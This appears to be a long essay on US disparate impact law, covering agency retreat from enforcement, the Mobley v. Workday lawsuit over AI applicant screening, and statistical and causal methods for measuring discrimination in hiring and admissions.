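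The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, has dropped disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination, effective July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would also stop bringing disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, the FTC believes that Congress has not authorized it to bring such claims and that they conflict with a "colorblind Constitution". The FTC will still pursue lenders for disparate treatment. It has also agreed to modify obligations in earlier settlements that relied on statistical evidence of disparate impact, including those with the car dealers Napleton and Passport.

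The fullest argument for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). The office, part of the Justice Department, interprets the law for the executive branch. In a reply to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, it concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional unless three corrections are made.

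The first correction would let an employer establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. Under the second, claimants would have to show from the start of a lawsuit that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices. Under the third, they would have to prove that an alternative with less impact would work equally well, taking its cost into account, and the employer would win if that were reasonably debatable.

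The second of these mostly repeats the statute, although "external factors" could revive the problem with *Griggs* if the phrase covers things like segregated schools. The first and third would change the law. In the 1991 Act, Congress said it was restoring the meaning that the Supreme Court had given business necessity before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* had said that an insubstantial justification was not enough, so the office's test would be easier for employers than the one Congress had found too easy. Under Title VII, claimants win if the employer either fails to prove business necessity or refuses a suitable alternative. The office would require them to produce an alternative in every case.

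The office makes a stronger argument about paperwork. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) contain the four-fifths rule for judging whether a gap is large enough to matter. They also explain how employers should validate a test that has a disparate impact, which means showing that it measures or predicts job performance. The office counted 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of validation study. A small employer could hardly meet that standard without hiring a specialist.

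None of this repeals the statutes. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can undo an act of Congress, and Title VII expressly sets out disparate impact. Employees and applicants can still sue under Title VII, and tenants can still sue under the Fair Housing Act. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides the executive branch but not the courts, and a later administration can withdraw it.

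State law is also unaffected. California's employment statute allows disparate impact claims, and Illinois now makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination. But claimants have lost the help of the EEOC, which, unlike a rejected applicant, can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

### Is disparate impact constitutional?

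The constitutional objection is that disparate impact law pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The standard example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, and white candidates did best. Fearing a disparate impact claim, the city threw out the results, and the candidates who had done well sued for disparate treatment and won. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote that the Court had only delayed having to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against government discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers always face this pressure.

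The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act that forbids discriminatory results imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants to read Title VII the same way. An indirect claim would then become another way of proving direct discrimination, and group disparities would matter only as evidence that an employer was hiding its intentions.

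Defenders can reply that the Supreme Court considered the danger of quotas in *Inclusive Communities* and responded by limiting disparate impact doctrine rather than abolishing it. A disparity alone never establishes liability. An employer worried about a test can check whether it predicts performance, or switch to a better test for everyone, and neither step requires treating any applicant differently because of race. *Ricci* also discourages employers from overreacting, since it held that an employer may not discard test results on racial grounds without a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case.

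Duke Power's loss is also awkward for the Office of Legal Counsel's position, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those are strong reasons to suspect Duke Power, but the reasons the Court gave were about the consequences of the company's requirements.

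The Supreme Court has not decided whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII are constitutional. The argument that such provisions push employers toward quotas would be very strong against a law that punished every imbalance, but Title VII requires proof that a practice caused the disparity and lets the employer justify the practice. If courts apply both rules rigorously, most of the pressure to hire by quota disappears, and courts have little need to excuse practices that are merely convenient. After *Callais*, though, it would be rash to predict that a majority of the present Court will agree.

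The Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion because age classifications are less suspect under the Constitution than racial ones. This exclusion matters for the most prominent American lawsuit about AI in hiring, in which the age claims have advanced furthest.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells personnel software that handles job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every application failed. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 the court let disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software.

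Mobley challenges the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application and labels how well they match, from "strong" to "low". Mobley also alleges that another tool learns which candidates an employer tends to disfavour and recommends fewer people like them. Workday says that this second tool only connects employers to other companies' products, and that customers can turn off or ignore Workday's AI features.

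In her 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that hundreds of employers using different features in different ways do not amount to one policy. Lin called the AI recommendation system a "unified policy" because the group includes only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, and whose result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The group excludes people whom an employer filtered out by its own criteria; in their case, she wrote, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age.

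She accepted that the tool's effect might be larger at some employers than at others, and that it might have no effect at some. The effect of a national company's single promotion policy can also vary by region, and statistics can still show the policy's net effect. Whether Workday's AI disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for the whole group, so their claims succeed or fail together.

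Lin also held that applicants can ask the court to stop the practice without proving that they were qualified or would have been hired, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want damages may later have to prove more about their own applications. *Essop* takes a similar approach, addressing the group's disadvantage before the individual's case.

The word "unified" means less than it seems to, because at this stage the judge asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible. She allowed Workday to present evidence later that its AI does not work in a unified way, or that any disparity comes from employers' own preferences.

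The rulings since then have been about which claims may continue. Workday argued that the federal age statute protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that on a motion of this kind, the court decides whether there would be a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. The ruling therefore settled no facts about the software.

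On 22 June Lin also let the claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, warn companies that the state's law may therefore protect applicants who live elsewhere. In the latest ruling, on 6 July, Lin refused to allow Workday an early appeal of her decision on the age statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

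In November Workday asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests in March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, and that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge has not ruled on these claims. If they are right, the plaintiffs have not yet shown that there is an age gap or what caused it.

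Workday says that the plaintiffs describe the same pattern of rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as at nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers with and without the feature is the right approach, but this comparison covers only the plaintiffs, whose applications mostly failed. It doesn't measure the gap between older and younger applicants, which is the subject of the claim.

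Suppose that employers without an AI screening tool interview 3 percent of applicants of any age, while employers with one interview 4 percent of younger applicants and 2 percent of older ones. An older applicant would be rejected 97 times in 100 without the tool and 98 times with it, a difference no applicant could notice. Yet the tool would have made older applicants half as likely as younger ones to get an interview, instead of equally likely. To test for this effect, an analyst would need the interview rates of both age groups at both sets of employers. The employers would also have to be recruiting for similar jobs, because a firm that buys AI screening may differ from one that doesn't in other ways that affect older applicants.

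The plaintiffs therefore still have to prove that the AI assessed the people in the group, that older applicants came off worse, and that the AI caused this and not the employers. Only after that would the court reach the question of justification. (For age claims the defence is easier than business necessity. The employer has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.)

### Are algorithms easier to challenge than managers?

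*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a 2026 essay by the American law professors Kim and Eisler, argues that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits the human managers for whom courts developed it. Many scholars have worried that the law cannot cope with algorithms.

Kim and Eisler start from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which about 1.5 million women tried to bring a joint claim over pay and promotion. The company had left these decisions to local managers, and the Supreme Court found no common way of using that discretion that could connect the claims. Kim and Eisler argue that an algorithm is the sort of specific practice that was missing. It applies the same criteria to everybody, so its results contain less noise than the decisions of thousands of managers with different moods and prejudices. Anyone with access can also run it again. They also call it "flat", meaning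 that it is one process with fixed weights, whereas a manager has many motives that no outsider can separate.

Being able to rerun a model is as useful here as in a direct claim. An analyst can score last year's applicants again without the feature that the claimant objects to and measure how the gap changes, whereas nobody can rerun last year's promotions without a manager's habits. The analyst can also test a less discriminatory alternative by rescoring the same applicants.

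Kim and Eisler are also right that a claimant doesn't need to know how a model works to show a disparity. The courts in *Griggs* and *Essop* never learned exactly why particular candidates failed their tests, and a neural network's decisions are no harder to explain than those failures.

Kim and Eisler's description fits a single model better than it fits the systems that employers buy. The software in *Mobley* has several features, which customers configure themselves, and a recruiter usually stands between the score and the decision. Rerunning the software would reveal a gap in the scores but not how recruiters used them. The result also depends on who applies. A model that gives older and younger nurses similar scores may give older and younger programmers different ones. Kim and Eisler cite *Mobley* as proof that an algorithm is an identifiable practice, but the order they cite was provisional,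 and Workday now disputes whether the system is unified.

They also expect opaque models to be hard to defend, since a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to prove business necessity. This seems too optimistic, because the *Uniform Guidelines* accept data showing that a test's scores correlate significantly with important aspects of work. An employer could compare the scores of the people it hired with their later performance, and so produce such data for a model that nobody understands. Correlation can therefore help the defendant too. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's first correction, the employer would need even less evidence.

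The more serious obstacle, which Kim and Eisler themselves stress, is that applicants lack information. Many never learn that an algorithm assessed them. Those who do know can see only their own rejection, and they cannot calculate a gap between groups without everyone else's results. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* face this problem. Workday has tested its software for bias, but the court ruled on 1 June 2026 that lawyer-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360. If Workday is right that the records contain no ages, the plaintiffs cannot measure the disparity directly either. In 2025, Judge Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute for ages when she was deciding whom to notify. They might work here too, though some older applicants leave them out.

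Kim and Eisler propose letting testers who submit invented applications bring claims, giving regulators a right to audit aggregate results, and requiring employers to report the outcomes of their algorithms by protected group. Large American employers already report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC. Reports on applicants would be more useful, because a workforce total does not show who applied and failed. But they would have to cover age and record which applicants the software had scored and whether the recruiter could see the score.

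## Measuring the gap between groups

Before anyone can argue about what caused a disparity, they have to measure it. Suppose that over a year 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs at a large firm, which hires 310 of the men and 190 of the women. Lawyers and statisticians usually describe such a gap with a difference, a ratio and a significance test, and these can lead to different conclusions.

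### Three measures of one gap

The firm hired 31 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women, a difference of 12 percentage points. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. The number of jobs it represents depends on the number of vacancies. If the firm could have taken on extra staff, hiring women at the men's rate would have given women 120 more jobs. If it had only 500 vacancies, equal rates would have given each sex 250 jobs, 60 more than women received.

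Dividing 19 by 31 gives a selection ratio of 0.61, so a woman was 61 percent as likely as a man to be hired. The four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The firm hired 310 men, so it would have needed to hire at least 248 women to satisfy the rule.

The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. A firm that hires 90 percent of men and 78 percent of women has a gap of 12 points, but its ratio is 0.87, so it passes the four-fifths rule. A firm that hires 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women has a gap of only one point but a ratio of 0.5. *Representative Cross Section* (2026), a legal note on jury pools, argues that courts fail small minorities when they look only at the absolute difference. If a group makes up 4 percent of a district and never appears in its jury pools,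 the difference is only four points. The note recommends using the difference, a proportional measure and a significance test together. Ratios also have a weakness, because they change when the analyst counts rejections instead of offers. If a firm hires 31 percent of men and 19 percent of women, the hiring ratio is 0.61, but women are only 1.17 times as likely as men to be rejected, which makes the disparity look much smaller.

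Neither measure takes account of how many people applied. If ten men and ten women apply and the firm hires three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more job for a woman would close the gap. A significance test deals with this by assuming that every applicant had the same chance and working out how large a gap luck would then produce. The firm hired 500 of its 2,000 applicants, or 25 percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two rates, is

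√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. The actual gap of 12 points is about six times as large. If men and women really had equal chances, a gap this wide would turn up less than once in a billion years of hiring. (That is not the probability that the firm is innocent. It is the probability of such figures if nothing but luck separated the two groups.)

The number of standard errors depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. If the firm had hired 31 of 100 male applicants and 19 of 100 female applicants, the difference and the ratio would be the same as before, but the gap would be only about two standard errors. If it had hired 31 percent of 100,000 men and 29.8 percent of 100,000 women, the gap would be almost six standard errors, even though the ratio would be 0.96. A significance test therefore helps to rule out luck but is a poor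 guide to whether a gap is big enough to matter.

The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule from its own policy. The agency has sent its plan to rescind the *Uniform Guidelines* to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Title VII does not mention the four-fifths rule, so claimants could still use the ratio as evidence. A separate proposal, listed in Constangy's *The Big Ten*, would end related record-keeping requirements. This could weaken claims more than rescinding the guidelines would, because calculating a selection rate requires knowing who applied.

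### Ruling out chance

American courts took up significance tests in a case about grand juries, which decide whether prosecutors may put a suspect on trial. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American man convicted of a crime in Hidalgo County, Texas, complained that the county called too few Mexican Americans to serve. They made up 79.1 percent of the population but only 339 of the 870 people the county summoned over 11 years.

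In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared these figures with a random draw. Choosing 870 people at random would produce about 688 Mexican Americans on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of about 12. The actual number was 29 standard deviations below the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 10^140 draws. The Court said that in large samples, a social scientist would begin to doubt that a draw was random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations". A random draw produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about one time in 20, and more than three about one time in 370.

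Texas let a few jury commissioners pick people they considered suitable, however, and nobody had claimed that the county drew names at random. The Court noted that this system was highly subjective and that commissioners could easily recognise Spanish surnames. Together with the figures, these facts made a prima facie case of intentional discrimination, so the state had to offer an explanation. The state lost because it never called the commissioners to testify.

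Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, agreed that the shortfall was not due to chance but doubted that anyone had intended it. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican American. A lower court had suggested that commissioners tended to choose people from their own, better-off social class. The majority roughly checked another innocent explanation, schooling. Mexican Americans made up 65 percent of adults over 25 with at least some schooling, and the probability of selecting so few of them at random from that group was still less than 1 in 10^50.

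Powell's logic was sound, because a disparity, however many standard deviations it spans, cannot show whether it came from prejudice or from a preference for one's own class. But the majority had a good reason to make the state explain itself, since only the commissioners knew how they had chosen.

### One table, three explanations

The firm could have come to hire 310 men and 190 women in different ways. It may, for example, prefer applicants with experience in its trade.

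In one version, the firm is biased against women. Equal numbers of men and women have experience, but the firm hires 40 percent of the experienced men and only 25 percent of the experienced women. It also marks down women without experience.

In another case, the firm hires 40 percent of experienced applicants and 10 percent of the rest, regardless of sex. Fewer women than men work in the trade, so a smaller share of the firm's female applicants have experience.

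In a third case, the firm also applies the same standard to everyone, and many experienced women work in the trade. But the firm found most of its male applicants through industry contacts and most of its female applicants through an advertisement aimed at beginners.

| Explanation | Experienced men hired | Other men hired | Experienced women hired | Other women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against women | 280 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 175 of 700 | 15 of 300 |
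| Difference in qualifications | 280 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 70 of 700 |
| Recruitment | 280 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 70 of 700 |

The hires in each row total 310 men and 190 women, so any test that uses only the hiring rates must give the same result for all three firms. Each firm has a gap of 12 percentage points, or about six standard errors, and a ratio of 0.61.

Data on experience would identify the biased firm, because that firm treats men and women with similar backgrounds differently. The data would not distinguish a shortage of experienced women from one-sided recruitment, since those two rows are identical. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look outside the hiring records, at who works in the trade and where the firm advertised. If experienced women are scarce, a claimant can challenge the preference for experience as indirect discrimination, and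 the firm can defend it as necessary for the job. If the firm's own recruitment produced the imbalance, she can challenge the recruitment instead, and the firm cannot defend it by showing that experience is useful.

Recruitment can also hide discrimination. If a firm's reputation deters all but the best-qualified women from applying, the women who apply may be hired at the same rate as men even though the firm rates them below equally qualified men.

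### The Berkeley admissions figures

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. The women's rate was just below four-fifths of the men's, and the gap was nearly ten standard errors. Each department chose its own students, so Peter Bickel and colleagues, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), looked for the departments responsible for the gap. They concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole.

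The six largest departments, usually labelled A to F, together admitted about 44 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Department A admitted 82 percent of female applicants and 62 percent of male applicants, and women also had higher rates in B, D (35 percent against 33) and F (7 against 6). Men had slightly higher rates in C (37 percent against 34) and E (28 against 24).

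The overall gap came from where people applied. About half of the men but only 133 of the 1,835 women applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. The other women applied to departments that rejected most applicants, including F, which rejected more than nine in ten. If every department had admitted women at its rate for men, about 30 percent of the women would have been admitted, the same as the actual share. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

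The figures contain no information about how good the applicants were, so they can't show that the university did nothing wrong. If the women who applied to a male-dominated department were much stronger than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias. Even the 82 percent admission rate for women in department A might have been higher under a fair process.

The even total also depends on gaps in different departments cancelling out. Department A admitted about 22 more women than it would have at the men's rate, which offset shortfalls of roughly 17 in C and 15 in E. Those two shortfalls are each about one standard error, so they could be due to chance. But the surplus in A would not help a woman whom a biased committee in C had rejected.

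Then there is the question of why women applied where they did. Bickel and colleagues blamed earlier schooling and socialisation, which steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Some departments may also have had a reputation for treating women badly, or have advertised in ways that discouraged them, in which case the university helped to create the pattern that seems to excuse it. The number of places in each field matters too. If a university gives more places to the subjects that men prefer, it has adopted a practice that disadvantages women, whether or not it can justify the practice. Comparing applicants within departments removes all of these effects from view. (How to split a gap into the part that passes through department choice and the part that does not is a separate problem.)

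### What more data can and cannot settle

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the Berkeley admissions case to define unresolved discrimination. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects it along any path in the causal graph that no resolving variable blocks. If department choice is a resolving variable, only the effect of sex within departments counts against Berkeley. If it isn't, because women avoided departments that had made them unwelcome, the effect through department choice counts too. Admissions data cannot settle whether department choice is a resolving variable, because that is partly a moral judgement.

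Even people who agree on the resolving variables may not be able to tell whether a model discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues call a fairness criterion observational if it depends only on how often each combination of prediction, protected attribute, other features and true outcome occurs (their joint distribution). Demographic parity and equalized odds are both observational. In hiring, equalized odds requires the model to accept the same share of men as of women among people who would do the job well, and likewise among people who would do it badly. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination.

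Their proof uses two causal graphs that can generate exactly the same joint distribution. A resolving variable blocks every path from the attribute to the prediction in only one of them. Because an observational criterion depends only on the joint distribution, it yields the same result for both graphs, and that result is wrong for one of them.

In an extreme version of the hiring example, every male applicant has experience, no female applicant does, and the firm hires some of the men and none of the women. Its records are equally consistent with a rule that requires experience and a rule that excludes women, and no amount of data from the same source would distinguish between the two.

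Real data would usually include a few experienced women, which would be enough to start telling the two rules apart. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their two graphs can match only if the data violate faithfulness, roughly the assumption that variables are not independent by coincidence, for example because two effects exactly cancel. They reply that such coincidences arise naturally when somebody designs a predictor. This seems right, since a developer can adjust a model until one input offsets another.

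The theorem therefore does not rule out using statistics to detect discrimination. Detailed records can sometimes show whether discrimination occurred, if an analyst assumes enough about the causal graph. Causal standards such as counterfactual fairness, which compares a decision with the one a person would have received had their race or sex been different, also rely on such assumptions.

### Compared with whom?

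The hiring example requires a list of applicants. Without one, a court has to decide how many people from each group an employer ought to have hired, and that number can decide the case.

Hazelwood, a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis, hired 405 teachers for the school years 1972–73 and 1973–74, of whom 15 (3.7 percent) were black. The trial court saw no problem with the small number of black teachers in the district, because only about 2 percent of its pupils were black. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that comparison and instead compared the district's teachers with qualified teachers in the local labour market. In St. Louis and its surrounding county, 15.4 percent of teachers were black. At that rate Hazelwood would have hired about 62 black teachers, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. Without the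 city, the figure was 5.7 percent, which gives 23 expected hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations.

Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city because the city's schools aimed for a teaching staff that was half black, which might have drawn black teachers away from the suburbs. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, noted that a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city when it hired them. The majority sent the case back for the trial court to choose a baseline, possibly somewhere between the two figures. The court needed a counterfactual, the number of black teachers Hazelwood would have hired if it had ignored race.

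The *Hazelwood* majority thought that reliable figures on actual applicants would be "very relevant". Justice White (1977), in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a companion case, complained that the Court had given them relatively little attention. Applicant figures show who wanted the job, but Hazelwood's recruiters had made no serious effort at Missouri's two mainly black four-year colleges. If this kept black teachers from applying, a comparison of hires with applicants would not show the effect.

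### The Montgomery County case

The choice of baseline is now before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a dispute over the county's selective middle schools. On 19 October 2026, the Court limited the case to whether the parents must show harm to Asian American pupils relative to their share of the applicant pool. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December and the school board's on 19 January 2027.

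The county changed its policy twice. Under a "field test" that began in 2017, it compared each pupil's score with scores at schools with similar poverty levels and gave weight to whether the child already had able classmates. At one school, the Asian American share of invited pupils fell from 45.6 percent in the three years before the change to 31.5 percent in the three years after. During the pandemic the county replaced this system with a lottery, which the parents now challenge. Pupils can enter the lottery if they score well enough compared with pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. In its first year, the Asian American share of places fell at two of the four schools and rose at the other two.

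The parents argue in the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that equal protection belongs to individuals, so a child who lost a place because of race should not have to prove that enough other children of the same race lost places too. They offer the fall in admissions as evidence, but they don't want courts to require a before-and-after comparison. They cite a New York case in which an appeals court let a similar claim proceed although the number of Asian American pupils admitted had risen in some years. That court reasoned that excluding some children because of their race is unlawful even if the policy doesn't reduce the group's total. Appeals courts elsewhere have required a group shortfall, and one trial judge in Boston has gone further and compared a group's share of places with its share of all school-age children.

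The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* replies that a policy has a disparate impact only if it makes admission harder for one race than for others. Asian American pupils' share of places was larger than their share of applicants at all four schools, and they were admitted at a higher rate than any other racial group. The board regards a one-year drop at two schools as weak evidence, especially when the other two had increases. It also denies that the lower court set a fixed rule. In its view, a claimant would have stronger evidence if their group's share of places fell below its share of applicants, but could rely on other evidence. It adds that the parents have no evidence of a racial motive, since the county adopted the lottery when the pandemic made its usual exam impractical.

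The applicant pool is a poor baseline for measuring a policy's effect. Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of applicants and wins 45 percent of places under an exam, and a new rule cuts its share of places to 35 percent. The group is still overrepresented, but it has lost ten of every hundred places because of the rule. The pool also changes with the policy. In its field test, Montgomery County screened every pupil instead of waiting for parents to apply, which brought in many more children from poor schools. This kind of change can shrink a group's share of the pool and make the group look better represented without giving it any more places.

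A before-and-after comparison comes closer to answering the causal question, but it works only if nothing else changed. In Montgomery County, the district dropped the exam, schools closed for the pandemic, and the final selection became a lottery. The old policy is also not necessarily a fair standard, since it may itself have favoured some groups.

A better method would apply both the county's rule and a single county-wide cut-off to the same children's scores, then count how many pupils of each race could enter the lottery under each rule. The parents have obtained some of the figures needed. They say that to enter the lottery for the science and technology schools, a child from one of the least poor schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, needed a maths score at the county's 93rd percentile, while a child from one of the poorest schools needed only the 60th. The full comparison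 would measure the effect of the local cut-offs on each group, but the parents would still have to prove that the county chose those cut-offs because of race.

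## Defining what changes when race or sex changes

Anyone with the children's scores can apply two admissions rules to them and compare the results. A direct discrimination claim requires a harder comparison, between what happened to one person and what would have happened if that person's race or sex had been different. An expert estimating the effect of race therefore has to say what "different" means. Two experts who use different definitions can get different results from the same records without either making a mistake.

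### "No causation without manipulation"

Holland denied that race and sex can be causes, a view summed up in his slogan "no causation without manipulation." On his account, a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, happen or not happen to the same person, as a doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it. Nobody can change a job applicant's race in this way. Holland concluded that people who say race caused an outcome are only describing a correlation.

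In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains that it is also a problem to decide when in a person's life race is supposed to change. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy makes himself up as a white man and gets a $50,000 bank loan without showing any ID. But Murphy had been black since birth, and his schooling, speech and sense of humour all came later. Holding these constant removes part of the effect of race, while letting them change means imagining somebody with a different life. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017 instead of Donald Trump. An analyst cannot change only the inauguration, because the election would also have to have gone differently.

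The fact that nobody can change a person's race or sex is not a strong objection by itself. Physicists can say what the moon does to the tides even though nobody can remove the moon. The economist James Heckman made a similar argument in reply to Holland, saying that Holland had confused an empirical problem with a theoretical one. The timing problem is more serious because it leaves unclear what researchers should calculate.

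### The decision-maker's perception

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, address both problems by studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant. A recruiter reading an application may perceive the applicant as black or white. The effect of perceived race is the difference between the decisions she would make in the two cases. An experimenter can try to change her perception by changing only the name on the application.

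If the treatment is the recruiter's perception of race, it begins when the recruiter first forms an impression of the applicant. The applicant's degree and past jobs were settled before that, so an analyst can hold them constant without removing any effect of the perception. An interview score comes afterwards, and the recruiter may have lowered it because of the applicant's race. Holding the score constant would then hide that discrimination.

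The difference mattered in a case in which the US Justice Department accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latinos. The department's expert used 20,059 traffic stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected the outcome of a stop, such as a warning, citation or arrest. In 2015 the judge found this unconvincing, partly because the expert had not controlled for factors such as the driver's manner towards the police. But as Kohler-Hausmann points out, officers learn about a driver's manner only after the stop. A driver may be curt because the officer was rude first, and an officer may describe the same behaviour as hostile in one driver and nervous in another. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for manner, as the judge wanted, could have concealed the effect in dispute.

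The approach leaves out discrimination that happened before the period it examines. Greiner and Rubin admit that it depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Suppose that 1,000 black and 1,000 white residents of a city carry small amounts of a drug. The police arrest 200 of the black residents and 100 of the white ones, and prosecutors charge half of each group. Perceived race has no effect on the prosecutors' decisions, yet they charge 100 black residents and only 50 white ones.

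*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) discusses a real study of this kind, in which Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged black and white people at similar rates when their alleged offences and arrest records were alike. Gaebler and colleagues made clear that their estimate covered the charging decision, not the earlier arrests.

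That limit is reasonable if the prosecutors are the only defendants, but not if a defendant also made the earlier decisions. For example, an employer might give women the dull assignments and then promote whoever has done the interesting ones. An analysis that starts at the promotion meeting and holds past assignments constant will show no discrimination.

### The constructivist objection

Some critics think that a comparison of two people who are alike in everything but race misses its target, however carefully the analyst chooses the starting point. Their argument, in outline, has four steps:

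1. Racial categories are not natural biological kinds. People created them through slavery, segregation and immigration law, and they consist partly of social facts, such as where members of a group tend to live and how the police treat them.
2. Someone who perceives a person as black therefore perceives more than skin colour. The perception brings expectations with it, and these affect how she reads everything else about the person.
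3. An all-else-equal comparison gives the black person and the white person the same address, schooling and arrest record. It holds constant some of the facts that make up the category.
4. All that still varies is an outward sign, such as skin colour or a name, so the comparison measures the effect of the sign and not the effect of race.

Kohler-Hausmann says this approach treats race like freckles. She compares it to asking what effect being Germany rather than Uruguay has on a country, after removing the differences in history, language and institutions.

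To illustrate the second step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. They see a witch casting a spell if the woman has warts and a pointed hat, and a lady talking to herself if she doesn't. Race can also change what people take an action to be. In research that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more inclined to see a push as violent if the person who pushed was black.

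Their main example is a prosecutor with two arrest files, one for a black man and one for a white man. Both files list the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, where the prosecutor expects to find a black arrestee but not a white one. Arrest records raise the same difficulty. A prosecutor who knows how heavily the police patrol black neighbourhoods may be more impressed by a black man with no previous arrests than by a white man with none. When the files match on neighbourhood or previous arrests, the men therefore differ in how unusual that entry is for someone of their race.

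This also makes it harder to set earlier discrimination aside. If prosecutors associate black people with crime partly because of how often the police have arrested them, then past arrests affect what prosecutors perceive today, and no statistical adjustment can remove that effect.

The same difficulty arises with sex. While *Bostock* was pending, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argued in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* that nobody can change a person's sex while holding everything else constant. Suppose a firm fires a man for wearing a dress. A woman in the same dress would be following the convention he broke. A woman who also broke convention would have to dress in a way people regard as masculine, so her clothes would differ from his. Dembroff and colleagues conclude that lawyers choose the comparison that fits what they already believe about which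 treatment is wrong. They propose that courts ask whether social expectations about men and women explain the firing, and then whether an employer should be free to act on those expectations.

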